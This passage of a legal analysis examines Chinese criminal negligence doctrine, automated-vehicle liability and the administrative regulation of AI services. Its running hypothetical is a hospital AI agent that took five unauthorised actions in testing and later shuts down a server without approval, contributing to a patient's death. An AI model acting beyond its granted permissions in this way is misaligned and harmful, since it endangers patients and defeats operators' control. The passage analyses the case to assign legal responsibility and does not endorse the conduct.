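The tests could also make things worse for the release manager. Once the manager had read the results, the case would concern what they actually foresaw as well as what they should have foreseen. If they recognised the danger but believed that hospitals would prevent it, they would be negligent through overconfidence. If they knew that an accident would happen somewhere and accepted it, a prosecutor might even argue that they acted with intent under Article 14.

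### Whether the person could have avoided the harm

A person who causes foreseeable harm is not always negligent. Yang Xufeng (2023), in *过失犯的结果回避可能性*, explains that older theories of negligence limited liability mainly by foreseeability, whereas under the newer theory a person who foresaw a danger is not guilty if they did what the law required to avoid it. He has courts consider avoidability in two steps. A court first looks at the situation before the act and asks whether the precaution was necessary and whether the person could have taken it, because the law cannot require the impossible. It then looks back from the harm and asks whether the precaution would have prevented it.

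Zhou Guangquan gives most weight to avoidability and proposes two duties for those who design and make AI systems. They must gather information about the risks, and they must use it to build in measures that remove those risks beforehand. These measures must form a systematic plan that is reasonable given the technology of the time. Zhou sees this second duty as the distinctive feature of negligence in an information society.

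For the hospital agent, the developer might gather information by investigating the five unauthorised actions, repeating the tests on a copy of a hospital network and collecting incident reports after release. The built-in measures might include requiring a person to approve any server shutdown and keeping a backup of patient records that the agent cannot reach. If the developer could have added the approval step in a few days and did not, the breach would be fairly clear. A breach would be harder to establish if the step would have made the agent useless and other safeguards were in place.

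A developer might reply that it could not have prevented decisions it cannot explain. Wei answers that a system is opaque to its users, not its manufacturer, and that experts can find out how it works by analysing its code. This seems too optimistic, because the code of a large neural network reveals little about why it made a particular decision, and Liu and Xu note that even its developers cannot fully explain how an input produces an output. Wei is more persuasive when he argues that a manufacturer that cannot explain how its product will behave should not entrust people's lives to it. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by making their software more complicated. But he concedes that opacity can never be eliminated, and would acquit a manufacturer that proved it had met the relevant production standards.

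Zhou's duties suit opaque systems better, because many safeguards work even when no one can explain the system's behavior. The developer can prevent the agent from shutting down a server without knowing why it would try. For the same reason, a court could find a breach without working out what happened inside the model.

Huang Chenchen (2020), in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任*, argues that because producers can control AI products remotely, they have a duty to disable or repair defective ones even after sale. So if another hospital had reported a shutdown a week before the patient died, the developer could have been negligent in leaving the agent running, even if releasing it had been reasonable. Huang would excuse a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with existing technology.

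Courts also have to avoid hindsight. According to *Criminal Liability for Traffic Accidents in the Scenario of AI-Assisted Driving*, a court can use everything learned since the accident to find the defect, but whether the defect was foreseeable depends on the technology available before the accident. An investigator might need only an hour to trace the hospital shutdown to one badly worded instruction, but that would not show that the developer should have found it among thousands of others.

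### Permitted risk and reliance on others

Zhou Guangquan limits punishment in two further ways, following the principle that criminal law should be used sparingly. One is permitted risk, which is danger the law tolerates because the activity is useful and reasonable precautions were taken. The other is the reliance principle, which lets people generally assume that others will behave properly.

In *自动汽车程序设计中解决“电车难题”的刑法正当性*, Chu argues that permitted risk requires both an overall benefit and compliance with a statutory duty to make the best possible effort. Wei explains that a benefit would not be enough by itself, because if a machine that caused fewer accidents than people automatically counted as a permitted risk, no accident it caused could be a crime. Likewise, the hospital agent might prevent ten system failures for every one it caused, but that would not excuse a developer who left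 out a cheap safeguard. Permitted risk would cover the danger that remained after the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

The reliance principle matters because several parties share control. The developer may expect hospitals to keep backups, and a hospital may expect the agent to stay within the permissions it was sold with. But a developer that hid the five unauthorised actions could not reasonably rely on hospitals to guard against them. A hospital that knew about those actions and still gave the agent full access would have little basis for relying on the developer.

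Nobody is criminally liable if designers, sellers and users all acted properly and could reasonably expect the others to do the same. Chu rejects closing this gap by making the user liable unless the product had an obvious defect, because users would then have to watch the machine constantly, which would defeat the purpose of handing the task over to it. Drawing on the German scholar Susanne Beck, he concludes that society should tolerate the gap. That is easier to accept if civil law compensates the victim's family, since only punishment would then be missing.

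Scholars also disagree about whether a person may rely on the machine itself. Yang Ning (2025) discusses the question for people who supervise automated vehicles, in *人机共驾接管失败时安全员的过失责任*. Those who would allow such reliance see it as an extension of the division of labour between people, provided the machine is trustworthy. A hospital's trust in an AI agent depends largely on the developer's testing and openness, so a court could often ask whether it was reasonable to trust the developer.

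### Whether the breach caused the harm

The prosecutor must also connect the breach with the result. In *客观归责方法论的中国实践*, Zhou Guangquan argues that courts should separate the factual question of whether the conduct led to the harm from the normative question of whether the law should attribute the harm to the defendant, for instance because the defendant created the danger that killed the victim. He finds that Chinese judges sometimes already reason this way, even without using the terms of objective attribution theory.

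The factual link is easy to show in the hospital case, since the agent could not have shut down the server if the developer had never released it. Attributing the harm to the developer is harder. Liu and Xu describe a system that develops new functions through autonomous learning after release. Releasing it was a necessary condition of the harm, but if a court also requires a sufficiently close connection, the unpredictable changes may break that connection. Long delays and the number of companies involved also make proof harder.

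A further problem arises if the patient might have died anyway. In *结果假定发生与过失犯*, Zhou Guangquan (2005) discussed a surgeon who delayed a cancer patient's operation by leaving his post to take a long-distance telephone call, although even prompt surgery might not have saved the patient. Zhou argued that a court should acquit if the breach did not clearly increase the danger and it is uncertain whether proper care would have prevented the result.

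Suppose the developer left out the approval step, but records show that the hospital's staff approved 98 of every 100 requests within two seconds (another invented figure). Someone would probably have approved the shutdown without reading the request, so the step would not have saved the patient. Zhou's 2005 argument would then favour acquittal on that breach. The developer might still be liable for failing to protect the backup, because that protection did not depend on anyone's attention.

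Liu and Xu would make causation easier to prove in some cases of cybercrime involving AI by accepting it if the defendant's conduct significantly increased the risk of harm. Zhou had used the lack of a clear increase in danger as a reason to acquit, but it does not follow that an increase is enough to convict, because the harm might have happened anyway. Liu and Xu's proposal would help prosecutors in cases with opaque systems, but it would shift some of the uncertainty about causation onto the defendant.

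### Which negligent harms are crimes

Even clear negligence leads to a conviction only if an offence covers it. The most general offence is negligently causing death, which Article 233 of the Criminal Law punishes with three to seven years in prison, or up to three in less serious cases. Article 235 punishes negligently causing serious injury with up to three years. In the hospital case, Article 233 could apply to the release manager but not to the company, because it does not cover organisations.

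Article 134's offence of causing a major liability accident applies to people who break safety rules in production or operations and so cause heavy casualties or other serious consequences. The sentence is up to three years, or three to seven in especially serious cases. Under a 2015 judicial interpretation, one death or direct economic losses of 1 million yuan can be enough. The prosecutor would have to identify a safety rule that the release manager broke and show that releasing software counts as production or operations. It is uncertain whether it does. Self-driving cars raise separate questions about the traffic offence.

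Many other harms have no matching negligence offence. If the agent's shutdown had caused only minor injuries, Article 235 would not apply. Article 286 covers only intentional damage to computer systems that has serious consequences, so if nobody was hurt and the hospital spent 3 million yuan restoring its records, a prosecutor would probably have to rely on Article 134. Negligently leaking state secrets can be a crime (Article 398), but there is no equivalent offence for negligently exposing patients' records. Negligent damage to public telecommunications facilities is a crime if it endangers public safety (Article 124), but a hospital's internal network would probably not qualify.

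Product offences don't fill these gaps either. Huang notes that producing goods that fail safety standards is an intentional offence, and that in 2020 China had no complete set of safety standards for AI products. Pi Yong (2022), in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, argues that existing offences are poorly suited to producers of self-driving cars and proposes punishing, in serious cases, those who refuse to carry out safety-management duties.

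### Narrower liability or earlier prevention

Scholars draw opposite conclusions from these difficulties. Chu wants to narrow criminal negligence to keep criminal law as a last resort and protect AI's long-term development. He argues that criminal law is poorly suited to controlling modern risks in general because it deals with past wrongs. He also fears that criminal liability would discourage innovation.

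Wei replies that every industry could use the same excuse after negligently causing serious losses. He argues that a court cannot ignore an offence because a conviction might be bad for business, and that liability could just as well push companies to make better products. He also rejects the argument, which he attributes to Chu, that criminal law should wait because AI has no clear industry standards. By 2021, an official guide listed 72 standards projects for connected vehicles, and people owe a general duty of care even where no specific rule exists. His reply justifies keeping negligence offences available, but does not show how courts should judge new kinds of agents, for which standards may be much less developed.

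Yu Chong (2019), in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, wants criminal law to encourage prevention. He argues that prosecuting people after harm occurs is difficult because the machine's decision comes between their conduct and the result, which makes causation and fault harder to prove. He therefore wants AI companies to adopt compliance programmes, meaning internal systems for preventing and detecting offences. A company that carried out an effective programme could receive a lighter sentence or escape liability.

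Under such a programme, the company would first analyse its particular risks. Senior managers would be responsible for the programme, independent staff would run it, and employees could report problems anonymously. The company would also train its staff and have outsiders check the programme. During development, it would review the ethics of its algorithms and test them. After release, it would monitor the system, correct faulty code and keep records that investigators could trace. Yu compares this with an existing offence, refusing to perform duties to manage the security of information networks, which already gives internet companies a reason to improve their internal controls.

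The incentive is limited because a company cannot commit the offences of negligently causing death or causing a major liability accident, so it has no criminal liability for them that a compliance programme could reduce. The programme would mainly help individual managers show that they had met their duty of care. Rewarding companies directly would require offences that companies can commit, such as the network-security offence or the one Pi proposes.

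Yu also excludes dangers that a company cannot explain or control. This is fair to the company, since it cannot have a duty to do the impossible, but these may be the worst dangers of advanced AI. Zhou's duties could cover some of them, because a developer that cannot control a system after release may still be able to limit its access or decide not to release it.

In the hospital case, Chu would probably be the most reluctant to convict the release manager, especially if the tests had shown only harmless errors. Yu would ask what the company did with the five test reports. The compliance records would be a good defence if the manager had investigated the reports and added reasonable safeguards, but they would help the prosecutor if the manager had filed the reports unread.

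## Automated vehicles and defective AI products

Chinese law on AI is most detailed for vehicles. Traffic law already defines careful driving and police investigate serious crashes, so courts have a clearer standard and more evidence than they would in the hospital case. But courts first have to establish whether a person or the system was driving, because responsibility depends on it.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

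A 2021 national standard grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Wang Congqi (2024) explains in *Criminal Liability of Autonomous Driving System Suppliers in Traffic Accidents (Part I)* that at Levels 0 to 2 the system only assists, and the driver shares the work of watching the road and controlling the car. A Level 3 system does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, such as motorways in clear weather, but someone must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over in its design conditions, and a Level 5 car may not have a driver's seat.

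A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would bring automated driving into national law for the first time, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*. Article 95, in the unofficial translation *Draft Revision*, defines an automated vehicle as one that continuously performs all driving tasks in place of the driver under the conditions it was designed for. Driver assistance covers only some of those tasks. An automated vehicle counts as an ordinary car when automated driving is switched off, so responsibility could pass from the manufacturer to the driver mid-journey.

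Drivers can easily misjudge which kind of system they have, because carmakers use terms such as "quasi-L3". In National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026), Zhang Ning, who runs the robotaxi business at Pony.ai, argues that nobody should describe a function below Level 3 as automated driving.

### The driver asleep in the passenger seat

In September 2025 a drunk man surnamed Wang switched on his car's Level 2 assistance system, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. He had fitted a device that made the system falsely register a driver at the wheel. The car ended up blocking traffic and bystanders called the police, but there was no accident. The trial court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to one month and 15 days of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan, and he did not appeal, as Evelyn (2026) reported in *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving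 activated*.

The Supreme People's Court published the case as a guiding case on 13 February 2026. The issue was whether someone could be driving a car without physically controlling it. The court held that an assistance system cannot take the human driver's place. Anyone who activates one and deliberately evades its safety monitoring is therefore fully criminally liable, wherever they are sitting.

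These facts made the case fairly easy because drunk driving is a crime even without an accident. The court did not have to decide what Wang could have foreseen, or whether the manufacturer should have made the monitoring harder to fool. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) describes the ruling as leaving human drivers primarily responsible until cars are fully autonomous. But the holding concerns assistance systems and does not settle who is driving when a Level 3 system is in control.

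A sober but inattentive driver who kills someone while using driving assistance is still driving, and so can commit the offence of causing a traffic accident (Article 133 of the Criminal Law). *Criminal Liability for Traffic Accidents in the Scenario of AI-Assisted Driving* reaches the same conclusion about drivers, but argues that a manufacturer or AI supplier could instead be guilty of negligently causing death or serious injury if a technical defect led to the crash. Where the driver and the manufacturer were both negligent, it proposes limiting the manufacturer's liability by applying the thresholds of the traffic offence.

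Without such a limit, an engineer could be guilty of negligently causing death when an equally careless driver was not guilty of the traffic offence. A driver who shares the blame for a fatal crash equally with someone else generally commits the traffic offence only if at least three people die, whereas one death is enough for negligently causing death.

### What the draft law would change

The draft had its first reading in the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on 25 August 2026. It has 170 articles, according to *China proposes new safety rules for autonomous vehicles and electric bicycles* (Yang Zekun, 2026). It still appears to be a draft, with no sign of a second reading by early December 2026. Chinese legislators normally read a bill three times before voting on it.

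Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for traffic violations that occur while a vehicle's automated function is active, Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. A manufacturer that believes the function was unrelated to the violation must prove it, as *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving* confirms. This burden is reasonable because the manufacturer usually has the driving data.

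Despite the title of Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026), the rule covers only violations such as running a red light, which the police punish administratively. It does not determine who compensates an injured person or who has committed a crime. Under Article 91, compulsory insurance pays first, and the "motor vehicle party" owes the rest if the car hit a blameless pedestrian. Article 91 does not identify that party when nobody is driving, though the owner seems most likely. Article 93 also makes manufacturers and sellers liable for crashes caused by product defects.

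Fines alone would do little to deter a carmaker. The draft sets the ordinary fine for a driver at 50 to 200 yuan and leaves detailed rules on violations by automated vehicles to later measures. If the same amounts applied, running 1,000 red lights would cost a manufacturer at most 200,000 yuan, roughly the price of one car. Article 101 is a more serious threat because regulators could order a manufacturer to suspend or stop the use of a dangerous driving system and recall the vehicles.

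Other duties apply before any accident. A new model must pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules, and its manufacturer must ensure that the automated function cannot start outside its design conditions (Article 96). The manufacturer must also train owners and tell them truthfully what those conditions are (Article 102).

The chapter does not require a Level 3 user to stay alert and take over. Pi Yong writes that the Ministry of Public Security proposed such a duty earlier, but that officials doubted it was reasonable and the provision did not pass. The omission already matters because regulators permitted two Level 3 models to begin trial operation in December 2025.

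### Compensation, advertising and driving data

In some crashes, a driver-assistance system switches itself off about a second before impact and prompts the driver to take over, so the carmaker can say that the driver was in control. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels 28 metres in that second, and most drivers would barely have begun to brake.

The 2026 Opinions make it harder to leave the whole loss with the driver. If a vehicle defect and the driver's fault together caused the same harm, the victim can claim from the driver and from the manufacturer or seller in one case. CCTV Finance's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026) notes that the Opinions cite Article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which each defendant pays a share that matches their responsibility, or an equal share if the court cannot tell. Suppose a driver was looking at a phone when the car's defective software missed a parked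 lorry, and the injured passenger lost 1 million yuan. A court that put 40 per cent of the responsibility on the manufacturer would order it to pay 400,000 yuan. The manufacturer would not owe the driver's 600,000 yuan, even if the driver had no money.

National Business Daily suggests that the rule could end the practice of blaming drivers after a last-second handover. This may be too optimistic, because the claimant must still show a defect. A mandatory standard that takes effect on 1 January 2027 defines combined driver assistance as a system for drivers who keep watching the traffic and controlling the car. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the driver should already have been braking, and the claimant could reply that a reasonable design would have given an earlier warning.

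The outcome may depend on the car's records. Courts can order a manufacturer, seller or operator that controls the data to provide true and complete records of what the system did, as far as the case requires. Ji Xuehong, a car-industry researcher quoted by National Business Daily, would go further by putting more of the burden of proof on whoever has more information. He adds that the records could protect a carmaker, for example by showing that the driver ignored a request to take over.

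Consumers can also claim against a manufacturer or seller that harmed their rights by misleading them about a car's level of automation or what it can do. The court was concerned that businesses were advertising driver assistance as automated driving and so encouraging drivers to relax. The rule protects consumers, so an injured pedestrian would probably have to use the advertising as evidence of fault or a defect instead.

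| | Assistance active | Automated driving active |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic violation | Driver | Manufacturer or importer, if the draft becomes law |
| Compensation beyond insurance | Driver's side, and the manufacturer or seller if the car was defective | Vehicle's side, and the manufacturer or seller if the car was defective |
| Crime | Driver; possibly the manufacturer's staff | Disputed |

### Pi Yong: the manufacturer stays responsible

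A duty to take over from an automated system can leave one person with all the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had set up the car so that in some emergencies only the human safety driver could brake, and American investigators found the company's risk assessment inadequate. Yet prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty and received three years' probation, as Wang Congqi recounts.

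Pi objects to takeover duties partly because they shift manufacturers' responsibility onto drivers. Pi compares taking over from a Level 3 system to grabbing the reins from a coachman who is about to faint. Pi also argues that people would get worse at handling emergencies as they drove less. Pi would therefore restrict Level 3 cars to experiments and training algorithms, and allow only Levels 4 and 5 into general use.

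Pi argues that a manufacturer cannot commit the traffic offence because it does not drive. The offence of making substandard products depends on a safety standard. A demanding standard would delay useful cars, while a lax one would amount to a licence to kill, because companies could treat compensation as a business cost. Pi cites Ford, which calculated that recalling its Pinto cars to fix a dangerous fuel tank would cost more than paying for the injuries.

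Pi's alternative makes the manufacturer responsible for as long as the car is in use, because nobody else can control every car directly. Before sale, the manufacturer would have to meet a standard that put the public first. A car could not swerve onto a pavement to save its passengers, for example, and if there were people in every direction, it would have to brake in its own lane. After sale, the manufacturer would have to monitor its cars, update their software and stop their algorithms from changing without review. It would also have to step in remotely if a car was in serious danger or a passenger pressed an emergency button. Meeting the standard would make it lawful to produce the car, but would not end these duties.

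This gives the duties to the party best able to perform them, but Pi's proposed offence of refusing to carry them out may be too narrow, because a company that monitored its cars with too few staff would be doing the job badly but not refusing to do it. Pi also accepts that preventing cars from learning by themselves would restrict their development. The draft law adopts a milder version of Pi's approach. Manufacturers would be responsible for violations and regulators could suspend unsafe systems, but the chapter on automated vehicles does not include a general duty to intervene remotely or a new offence for manufacturers that neglect their cars.

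### Wei Chao: an opaque algorithm is no excuse

Wei considers only Level 5 cars that nobody has misused or hacked. He distinguishes manufacturing defects, such as a sensor that fails even though its maker took all possible care, from design defects, where a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. He treats a badly designed algorithm as a design defect, so releasing the car creates an impermissible risk even if the algorithm is opaque.

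Unlike Pi, Wei thinks a manufacturer can commit the traffic offence. He accepts that the passenger also helped cause the crash by starting the car and choosing the route. But a passenger can normally rely on the manufacturer's promise that the car will obey traffic law, and is guilty only if they knew the car might not.

Wei bases one example on a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in which the system failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. In his version, a car kills a pedestrian whose white clothes match the sky. Other scholars consider this an unforeseeable coincidence, but Wei replies that clothes often match their surroundings. He adds that Tesla improved its software soon after the real crash, so the technology to prevent it must have existed. The quick repair is good evidence that the harm was avoidable, but weaker evidence of negligence, because the crash had shown the engineers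 what to fix.

In the second example, a car mistakes a dark-skinned pedestrian for the road surface. Wei cites research in which detection systems did 5 per cent worse on people with darker skin. Even if a manufacturer had reduced this gap as far as it could, Wei would not treat the remainder as a permitted risk, because the state would then be giving some people's lives less protection. He would keep such cars off the road. If that proved impossible, he would require a backup program that slows the car and sounds the horn when detection is uncertain, and stops it if the uncertainty remains.

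The ban could harm the people it is meant to protect. In a hypothetical example, human drivers kill six dark-skinned pedestrians, while automated cars driven the same distance kill three dark-skinned and two light-skinned pedestrians. Banning the automated cars would remove the inequality but double the deaths among dark-skinned pedestrians. The backup program would address the danger more directly.

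Wei and Pi also disagree about safety standards. Wei accepts compliance with production standards as a defence, which could undo much of his argument about opacity if the standards barely cover algorithms. The continuing duties in Pi's account avoid this problem because meeting the standards at production does not excuse the manufacturer's later failures.

### Huang Chenchen: disabling and repairing products after sale

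Under Article 1206 of the Civil Code, a manufacturer or seller that discovers a defect after selling a product must promptly take measures such as stopping further sales, warning users and recalling the product, and is liable for any additional harm if it acts too late. Huang argues that failing to act can also be a crime of omission. Once an ordinary product is sold, its maker no longer physically controls it and can prevent harm only because it knows about dangers that buyers cannot see. Remote control gives makers of AI products more power to prevent harm, which in Huang's view widens their duty.

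Huang would require a manufacturer to warn owners and disable automated driving from its server if it learned that its cars could not recognise white lorries. The manufacturer could then repair the software remotely and recall only the cars that needed new hardware. Huang would also require updates when the technology improved, even if nobody had found a defect.

The duty has limits, but once a defect becomes known, the manufacturer can no longer argue that nobody could have discovered it. The manufacturer is not liable for changes an owner or a hacker makes to the software, unless it failed to build in protection against hacking. It is also not liable if an owner ignores a warning and reactivates a system the manufacturer has disabled. If a takeover alert fails while the driver is asleep against instructions, Huang would reduce the manufacturer's liability but not remove it. Huang leaves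 open whether a company must tell competitors what it learns about a defect, which could reveal trade secrets.

Disabling a system is a good remedy only if the product is safe without it. A person can drive a Level 3 car home, but a car without a driver's seat would be stranded, perhaps in a traffic lane. The duty to keep updating also seems too broad, because new software may not run on an old car and can introduce new faults. The duty would be easier to defend if it covered only known defects and serious risks that other accidents had revealed.

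Huang would also make it easier to prove that a defect caused a crash when nobody can trace the algorithm's decision. Huang would accept a statistical link if it made causation highly probable, an approach borrowed from Japanese pollution cases. Such evidence could justify disabling a whole fleet, but it is less convincing as proof that the defect caused one death.

### How far the rules carry over to general-purpose models

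A general-purpose model has no design operating conditions like a car's. The same model may draft letters and manage servers, so its developer could not comply with a rule like Article 96 by listing the conditions in which it may run. A provider could still set limits for a particular use. In the hospital case, the provider could have let the agent delete temporary files but technically blocked it from shutting down a server.

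The distinction between assistance and automated driving applies only partly to AI agents. A user who checks each action beforehand is like a driver with assistance, while one who sets a goal and lets the agent work alone is more like a passenger. But the same user may switch between these roles many times an hour, and may approve actions without reading them. The guiding case is more useful for users who deliberately bypass a model's safeguards. By analogy with the driver and his device, they should not be able to blame the model for what follows, though a prosecutor would still need an offence that covered the harm.

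The lack of standards is a bigger obstacle. Carmakers have traffic rules, a mandatory standard for driver assistance and a draft one for automated driving, planned for July 2027. General-purpose agents have no comparable code of conduct, so Article 97 has no obvious counterpart and a developer could not easily use Wei's defence of compliance. Wang Congqi would use technical norms to define the duty of care of companies that supply driving systems, and proposes an offence of designing or producing AI products that breach those norms. This approach would work for general-purpose models only once someone had written adequate norms for them.

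The harms also differ. Traffic law mainly protects against injury and property damage, whereas a model may leak records or help someone commit fraud, and few negligence offences cover such losses. Huang's argument is explicitly about AI built into physical products.

The duties after sale are easier to transfer, at least when a model runs on its provider's own servers. The provider can withdraw a dangerous version from every user at once, without stranding anyone on a motorway as disabling a car might. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, can warn users but cannot disable or repair their copies. Because Huang bases the duty on control, this developer would have less of a duty after release, and the law would have to rely more on the care the developer took before publishing.

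## Administrative duties and penalties for AI developers and for agencies that use AI

Chinese regulators can act against an AI company before an accident happens, because administrative rules require companies to file, test, label and monitor AI services. Most of these duties fall on providers. The main rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), exempt companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. A developer that only trains models therefore has few of these duties until it or one of its customers offers a model to the public.

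### A chatbot from launch to penalty

Suppose a company launches a chatbot for the Chinese public and later adds companion characters, which remember a user's troubles and offer comfort.

China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require a company to file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before launching a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators count public chatbots among these services. A company that fails to file risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, and Legal 500 expects these penalties to increase. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, a draft by scholars, would go further and require a licence for high-risk AI.

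The company must also assess the chatbot's security. A 2024 technical document, which preceded the current national standard, gives an idea of the level required: testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The drafters evidently expected any chatbot to give some bad answers. The translators of the final standard, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

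Since March 2026, organisations that develop AI have also needed an internal ethics committee, and outside experts must review three kinds of project. According to Legal 500, these are human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. The hospital agent that shut down a server would probably belong to the last group. Ethics review is one of the few duties that apply during development.

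Once the chatbot is running, Article 4 of the 2023 measures bans several kinds of output, including content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or is obscene. "Safety" in these rules therefore includes political control of content as well as protection from injury. The provider must also take steps to prevent discrimination when it designs the algorithm and chooses training data. Separate measures, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

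The companion characters are subject to further rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or ordinary question-answering. The company must therefore send the provincial cyberspace office a new safety assessment before it adds the characters, and again if the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

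The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated these measures in full, as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*. The provider may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and it must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly shows suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13). Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, complain that the measures leave unclear which companies they regulate, and propose different duties for direct and indirect providers. If an app's operator rents its model from another company, for example, the operator can read the conversation and reach the emergency contact, but the other company may be the only one able to retrain the model.

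Each year the provincial office reviews the assessment reports on paper. If a company has not carried out a proper assessment, the office can order a new one and inspect the premises. If regulators find a serious risk, they can summon the company's legal representative for an interview. They then issue a warning and order the company to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can shut down the service and fine the company up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if the breach harmed someone's life or health. These amounts match the ceilings that the State Council set in 2021 for fines that a ministry creates by itself, so the agencies had little room to set higher fines. The fines apply only where no statute or administrative regulation already sets a penalty.

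| Step | Rule | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | 2022 algorithm provisions | Cyberspace Administration, with other agencies | 100,000 yuan and suspension of updates |
| Security assessment | 2023 generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration, with other agencies | Suspension of the service; no separate fine |
| Banned content | Cybersecurity Law, Article 69 | Cyberspace Administration and other competent agencies | 10 million yuan and loss of the business licence |
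| Labelling | 2025 labelling measures | Cyberspace, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | Set by other laws; no separate fine |
| Companion features | 2026 human-like interaction measures | Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry, police | 200,000 yuan and closure of the service |
| Network security | Cybersecurity Law, Articles 61 and 62 | Cyberspace Administration and other competent agencies | 10 million yuan |

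The large fines come from the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 deals with AI, but it sets tasks for the state, such as supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring (translated in Cowhig 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). The article gives companies no enforceable duty, so regulators have to rely on the law's general provisions.

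Those provisions fit chatbots imperfectly. In CSET's translation, Article 49 requires a network operator to act when it discovers banned information that its users have published, and a chatbot's answer to one person is hardly information published by a user. Article 52 gives regulators a safer basis for action because it lets them tell an operator to stop transmitting banned information. Under Article 69, an operator that fails to comply with either article can be fined up to 2 million yuan in serious cases and 10 million in exceptionally serious ones. The managers and staff directly responsible can each be fined up to 1 million.

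The maximum fine for security failures is somewhat uncertain. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) gives it as 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure and 2 million for other network operators, whose previous maximum was 100,000. But in CSET's translation, the highest tier of Article 61 refers to failures by both groups. An ordinary provider could therefore face the full 10 million if its failure disabled, for example, a power company's main systems.

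Experts told 央视新闻 (2026), the state broadcaster's news service, that companies would now realise that violations cost far more than they bring in. That may be true for a small firm, but a provider earning 2 billion yuan a year takes in enough to cover the largest fine, 10 million yuan, in less than two days. A week's suspension would cost it more.

Regulators use these powers. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026), that the first phase of the campaign that began in April 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of unlawful information. These totals do not show how many companies paid a fine. Sheng Xiaobao, Liu Jinming and Yao Qian (2026), in *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究*, write that the police, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry have vague and overlapping responsibilities for AI content, which makes supervision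 less effective.

### Fault when nobody could predict the answer

Article 33 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) bars an administrative penalty against a company that proves with sufficient evidence that it had "no subjective fault", unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. This is a form of presumed fault, because officials do not have to prove carelessness first.

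Huang Xianxiong and Sun Xuekai (2022), in *过错内外*, welcome the article because agencies had commonly punished people without considering fault. They read it as mainly establishing presumed fault, while letting legislators require proof of fault in some fields and impose strict liability in others. They would keep strict liability within narrow limits and would not let an agency detain anyone on the basis of presumed fault.

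Yin Peipei (2018) made a similar complaint about internet regulation in *网络安全行政处罚的归责原则*. Yin argued that the Cybersecurity Law already required fault, because operators had to remove unlawful information only once they discovered it, but that regulators punished operators without asking what they knew, which made penalties arbitrary. The amended law still uses the word "discover", so a company accused under Article 49 could still make Yin's argument.

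Neither of these articles is about AI, so applying them to unpredictable answers requires deciding what counts as fault. Suppose the chatbot gives 1 million answers a day, and one in every 100,000 is a harmful answer that its filters miss. The company can expect about ten harmful answers a day but cannot predict which they will be. If fault means being able to foresee the particular answer, the company will almost always avoid a penalty. If it means failing to control a known type of risk, the company must show that its testing, filters and complaint handling were reasonable.

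The second reading is more convincing. The 2026 measures require providers to monitor risks, correct errors and recognise users in danger, and those duties would achieve little if unpredictability were a complete defence. This reading also resembles Zhou Guangquan's account of criminal negligence, under which even a low degree of danger requires precautions. But a provider that took every reasonable precaution should still not be penalised for a single bad answer. The agencies cannot remove this defence in their own measures, because under Article 33 only laws and administrative regulations can make exceptions.

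The burden of proof gives companies a reason to keep test results, filter settings and a log of complaints, since a company with no record of what it did will probably lose even if it was careful. The records matter for years because regulators normally have two years from the end of a breach to discover it, and five if it affected life, health or financial security and had harmful consequences.

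An agency may also waive the penalty for a first breach that causes slight harm if the company corrects it promptly. Article 73 of the Cybersecurity Law makes clear that this leniency applies to cybersecurity cases.

A regulator can order a company to correct a problem even if the company was not at fault. Chinese lawyers generally treat such an order as a remedy, not a penalty. For example, a regulator could accept that nobody had foreseen a dangerous kind of answer and still order the company to block it, after which the company could no longer claim that it didn't know about the problem.

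### When defying an order becomes a crime

Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law makes it an offence to refuse to perform duties to manage the security of information networks. A prosecutor must prove four things:

1. The defendant provided network services and failed to perform a security duty found in a law or an administrative regulation.
2. A regulator ordered it to correct the failure.
3. It refused.
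4. A serious result followed, such as the wide spread of unlawful information, a damaging leak of users' data or the loss of criminal evidence.

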